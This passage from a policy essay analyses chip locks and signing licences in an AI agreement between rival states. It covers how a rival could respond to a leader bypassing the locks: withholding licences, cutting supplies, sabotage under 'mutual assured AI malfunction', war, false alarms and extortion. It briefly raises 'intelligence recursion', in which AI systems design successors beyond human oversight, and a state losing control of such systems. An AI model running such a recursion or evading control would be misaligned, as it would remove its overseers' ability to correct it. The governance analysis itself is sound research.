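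But refusing to sign new licences might not hurt the forbidden project. If the chips enforce a ruleset, the project runs only on chips that the leader has already unlocked, which no longer need licences. The rival would shut down the leader's permitted AI services while the project continued. The leader might have to divert some unlocked chips to hospitals or banks, which would slow the project, but a government that expected to dominate its rivals might let those services suffer. Under a plain operating licence, the leader can do forbidden work on locked chips too, so refusing to sign would disrupt the project directly.

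A leader that could unlock all its chips in a day would lose almost nothing under either design. Refusing to sign is still the rival's safest response, because it can start signing again if it was wrong. The main risk is that the leader treats the stoppage as an attack on its economy and retaliates.

### Catching up, supplies and allies

The rival could also drop its own restraint. If its chips have no locks, it can start at once, but new data centres take between four months and a year to build. Theft might be faster, because a rival that stole the leader's best model could close a gap of months in days if it had the chips to run it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, which leaves their secrets within reach of well-resourced states. But a leader planning a breach would probably tighten its security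 first. A renewed race would also bring back the risk of catastrophe that the agreement had reduced.

Cutting off supplies works more slowly, because the chips already in the leader's data centres would keep working. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. If the leader's computing power would otherwise double every six months, as in Gan's model, a complete cut-off on day 42 would prevent about 25 per cent growth by day 100. A year after the cut-off, the leader would have a quarter of the computing power it had expected. A cut-off could therefore cripple a long project, or a plan to replace locked chips with new ones, but would hardly affect a project that could finish on existing chips.

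The rival also needs control over the suppliers. If the United States broke the locks, China could not order TSMC in Taiwan or ASML in the Netherlands to stop deliveries. It would have to persuade their governments or interfere with shipments by force, which could start the war it was trying to avoid.

Some of the leader's own allies might help. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state handed AI research over entirely to AI systems, even its allies would have reason for grave concern, because they too would be in danger if it lost control. But coalitions take time to act. Restoring sanctions on Iran in 2025 took a month, even though governments had agreed on the procedure ten years earlier. A leader far ahead could also offer wavering governments access to its AI systems, or threaten to withdraw it.

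### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known proposal for a faster response comes from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a major power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let it turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, and that fear of sabotage could deter both sides from seeking such dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because either could retaliate after an attack.

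A state would begin with covert operations, such as degrading a training run, and could move on to open cyberattacks. It would attack data centres physically only as a last resort. To reduce the danger of escalation, states would explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses. They would also build data centres far from cities and make their AI projects more visible to each other.

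Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They think sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are so large, and give off so much heat, that states cannot easily put them underground. They also expect intelligence agencies and military cyber units to prepare attacks on rival AI projects as part of their ordinary work. An agency that had already gained access to the leader's systems in this way might act within hours, while one that began looking for access on day 42 might not have it by day 100.

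Even a successful attack might only delay the leader. Suppose that on day 50 of the worked timeline the rival destroys every chip the leader has unlocked, but the leader has kept copies of its work and continues to unlock 5,000 chips a day. The leader would then finish on about day 137 instead of day 100. To delay it by more than those 37 days, the rival would have to attack again, when the leader would be expecting it, or destroy the locked chips as well.

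A leader far ahead might also become very hard to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage infeasible. If frontier projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, the rival could threaten only missile strikes, a situation the paper calls "dangerously unstable".

### Objections to sabotage

MAIM requires states to know how far their rivals have got with AI. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's creators acknowledge. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that MAIM also assumes outsiders can detect some stage of AI progress at which an attack would still prevent smarter-than-human AI.

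A chip lock could help a rival because a broken lock is easier to identify than a research programme that has become too autonomous. The broken lock would show that the leader had violated an agreement, but not how close the leader was to a dangerous system, so the rival would still have to judge how much time it had.

Rivals might have very little time to act on the warning. Hendrycks and Khoja cite another critic, David Abecassis, as arguing that an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They reply that most projections say it would take months or years, and that with better monitoring, states could agree to act at an earlier stage.

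Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of attack would deter a state, because a state that stops its project voluntarily loses roughly what it would lose in an attack. It may therefore prefer to carry on and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a determined state would have to divert resources to protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, they add, others would know that its intentions were hostile.

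An agreement with chip locks gives the leader more to lose. A leader that complies can keep running its permitted AI systems. If it defects, an attack on its data centres could destroy those systems along with the forbidden project. The objection from Rehman and colleagues is strongest when complying leaves a state with nothing.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford also criticises the comparison with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise him and Oscar Delaney as doubting that retaliation would be reliable or that a victim could identify its attacker. They reply that MAIM depends on neither, because its purpose is to disable a project before it succeeds. That seems right, but a victim that wrongly blamed a third country could still start a war.

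Aarne and Petrie call the blocs' mutual power to disable each other's chips a "less explosive" version of MAIM. It needs no malware or missiles, nobody would die, and the other side could resume work as soon as the dispute ended. But withholding licences stops only chips whose locks still work, while a missile can destroy any chip. The power to disable chips is therefore most useful before a breach, when the rival can use it to bargain. Once the leader has unlocked its chips, a rival that wants to stop them has to resort to malware or missiles.

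Other researchers want states to rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, so that an opponent would have less to gain from a conflict. Greater resilience could discourage a panicked attack on an honest leader. But it would also protect a leader that had broken its locks, so a rival that relied on sabotage to enforce an agreement would have reason to object.

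### Whether the rival would go to war

Katzke and Futerman explain why an attack could look rational. If superintelligent AI could disable a state's nuclear forces, that state would see a rival's project to build it as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, expecting the war to stay limited. It would know that the rival might retaliate with its full nuclear arsenal, but could prefer that risk to certain and permanent insecurity. Having non-nuclear weapons might make the state more likely to attack, because its planners could expect a milder reply.

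Katzke and Futerman think a state can race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries do not understand what is at stake, do not know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. A rival that demanded a key to the leader's chips plainly understands the stakes, and it would learn about the project from an open breach. If it is far behind, it also has little hope of winning.

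Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are much less worried. They examine three scenarios in which states might fight over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks). They think war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its monopoly on such AI than to prevent another state from gaining one. Patell and Guest place this work at the low end of the range of estimates, and place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

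A low probability of war, though welcome, makes the tripwire a weaker deterrent. In the earlier illustration, a leader that valued winning at three times the status quo would break the agreement unless it thought a ruinous response was more than 61 per cent likely. If leaders agree with Burdette and Demelash, they will not expect rivals to go to war over a broken lock, and lesser responses may not be ruinous.

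Reiter and Poast dispute the value of small garrisons as tripwires. A broken chip lock would do even less than a garrison to remove doubt about whether a rival would risk war, because breaking it kills nobody. A president would have to ask the public to risk war because technicians in another country had altered computer chips.

The comparison with the Berlin garrison understates the lock's value as a tripwire in one respect. The garrison had to convince the Soviet Union that Americans would fight for somebody else's city. A rival that holds a key to the leader's chips is worried about its own survival, so it needs less to push it into acting. Its difficulty is recognising that its survival is at stake when the only evidence so far is damaged seals and missing licence requests.

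### What a surviving nuclear deterrent would change

The leader's AI project is a less urgent threat to a rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after the project succeeded. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), the two researchers argue that AI probably will not take this ability away. They accept that if it did, one state could gain unrivalled power to threaten and coerce others.

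In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues instead that a large lead in AI could upset the balance that has limited conflict between great powers since the late 1950s. If one side could destroy the other's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, the war could begin and end within hours.

If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, even a late warning would be useful. In the worked timeline, it is too late to respond once the leader finishes its AI system on day 100. But if the rival's nuclear forces were still secure on that day, the leader would have to develop and deploy a way to defeat them. If that took another year, the rival would have 423 days of usable warning instead of 58.

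The rival could use the warning time to protect its deterrent by sending more submarines to sea, dispersing mobile missiles or building new weapons. Russia built new weapons after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The rival could move submarines and mobile missiles within days or weeks, without attacking anyone. But forces on high alert are more prone to accidents, and the leader might mistake the dispersal for preparations to strike.

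A nuclear deterrent protects a state against conquest more reliably than it protects an agreement about chips. The leader would probably not believe a threat of nuclear war over a forbidden training run, and it could use its new AI to dominate trade and technology without giving the rival a reason to launch. A rival that cared only about survival might accept this, but one that wanted to preserve the balance of power would have to act before the leader finished the training run.

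### Acting on a false alarm

In the earlier illustration, inspectors find a suspicious sign, such as a damaged seal, in 10 per cent of years even when the leader is honest. Over a ten-year agreement, an honest leader would have a 65 per cent chance of causing at least one false alarm. If every alarm led to a missile strike, the agreement would be more dangerous than no agreement.

How sure the rival should be depends on the response it has in mind. Let F be the harm it does by responding to an honest leader, and M the harm it avoids by responding to a dishonest one. It should respond if the probability that the leader is cheating exceeds

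F/(F + M)

The figures in the table are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary.

| Response | Harm if the leader is honest (F) | Harm avoided if it is cheating (M) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold licences for a week | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Cut off chip supplies | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Sabotage a data centre | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| Missile strike | 150 | 100 | 60% |

In the earlier illustration, one official thought cheating 24 per cent likely after a suspicious find, and a colleague thought it 72 per cent likely. Both would then withhold licences, but only the colleague would support a strike. A second, independent check could bring their estimates closer. If it was as informative as the first, another suspicious find would raise the first official's estimate to 65 per cent, and a clean result would lower it to 12 per cent.

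If the leader can unlock its whole fleet in a day, rivals may have no time for a second check. A rival that feared such a breakout would be tempted to act on the first sign. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead states to attack too early, but say that any race for superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. Locks would not remove the danger, because although inspectors can clear up some suspicions by examining chips, broken seals and faulty records create new ones.

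### Keys as a means of extortion

A rival might also stop signing when there had been no breach, to get tariffs lifted or obtain the leader's best models. Aarne and Petrie note that some people would welcome part of this leverage, because a group of states could use it to demand safer AI or a fairer distribution of its benefits. But if the rival used its key for extortion, other governments might sympathise with a leader that bypassed the locks.

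One remedy would be to let any one of several major states sign a licence, so that the chips would stop only if all of them refused. For a lock on the leader's chips, the group would have to exclude the leader, which could otherwise sign for itself. If the group consisted of the rival and four neutral states, the rival could not extort anything alone. But the leader could keep its chips running after a breach if just one of the five were willing to sign.

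Voting on the rules would not solve the problem either. Suppose five states have one vote each and any four can change the rules. Four of them could agree to slow a type of chip used mainly by the fifth. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes on their own, which brings back the veto that voting was supposed to avoid.

They also suggest that a state could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs. This could prevent the state from secretly approving two conflicting versions of the rules, though the details need more research. The processor would not force a state to sign. The leader's best protection against extortion is probably a generous fallback for chips without a licence.

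### A warning that brings on an attack

Clear evidence of a breach would also give the rival a deadline. A government that believed it had 58 days before it fell permanently behind might attack on day 57, even if it would have done nothing without the warning. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this pressure to be greatest for states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia. Such a state might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A key that still worked on most of the leader's chips would preserve some of that hope.

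If the leader saw the rival dispersing missiles or probing the leader's data centres, it might attack before the rival was ready. This would be consistent with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that states are more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one.

Patell and Guest criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that states can never trust a rival with superintelligence, without considering how the rival might earn some trust. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to stabilise the balance with the Soviet Union rather than to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war. A leader that had to unlock some chips in an emergency could show similar restraint by inviting inspectors to watch or by leaving the rival's submarines alone. But these gestures help only a leader that wants to avoid dominance, or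 at least wants its rival to believe that it does.

### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Daley wants the parties to decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what will follow. His proposal combines monitoring during training with a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity. The consequences would escalate in steps and could include more inspections or suspending access to each other's markets.

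Licences would suit such a scheme because the rival can withhold them in small amounts. If a seal was damaged, the rival could sign one-day licences for the affected site instead of 30-day ones, leaving the leader less computing to use if it was cheating. If the leader refused an inspection, the rival could stop signing licences for that site, and later for the whole fleet. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught in a violation could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. They concede that this would be difficult, since anyone who found one secret data centre would wonder whether there were others.

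Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on precise rules. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, but they have not said how destructive it would have to be. An agreement on chip locks could set exact penalties for small breaches and leave the response to a large one deliberately vague. If every penalty were exact, a leading state could calculate which breaches were worth the penalty.

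Responding in steps also takes time. If the rival waited until day 42 and then took six steps at two-week intervals, it would reach the last on day 112, after the point of no return. If it took the first step on day 7, when inspectors found the first altered chip, it would reach the last on day 77, with 23 days left. It could confirm the breach along the way, but only if the early steps did little enough harm to be taken on weak evidence.
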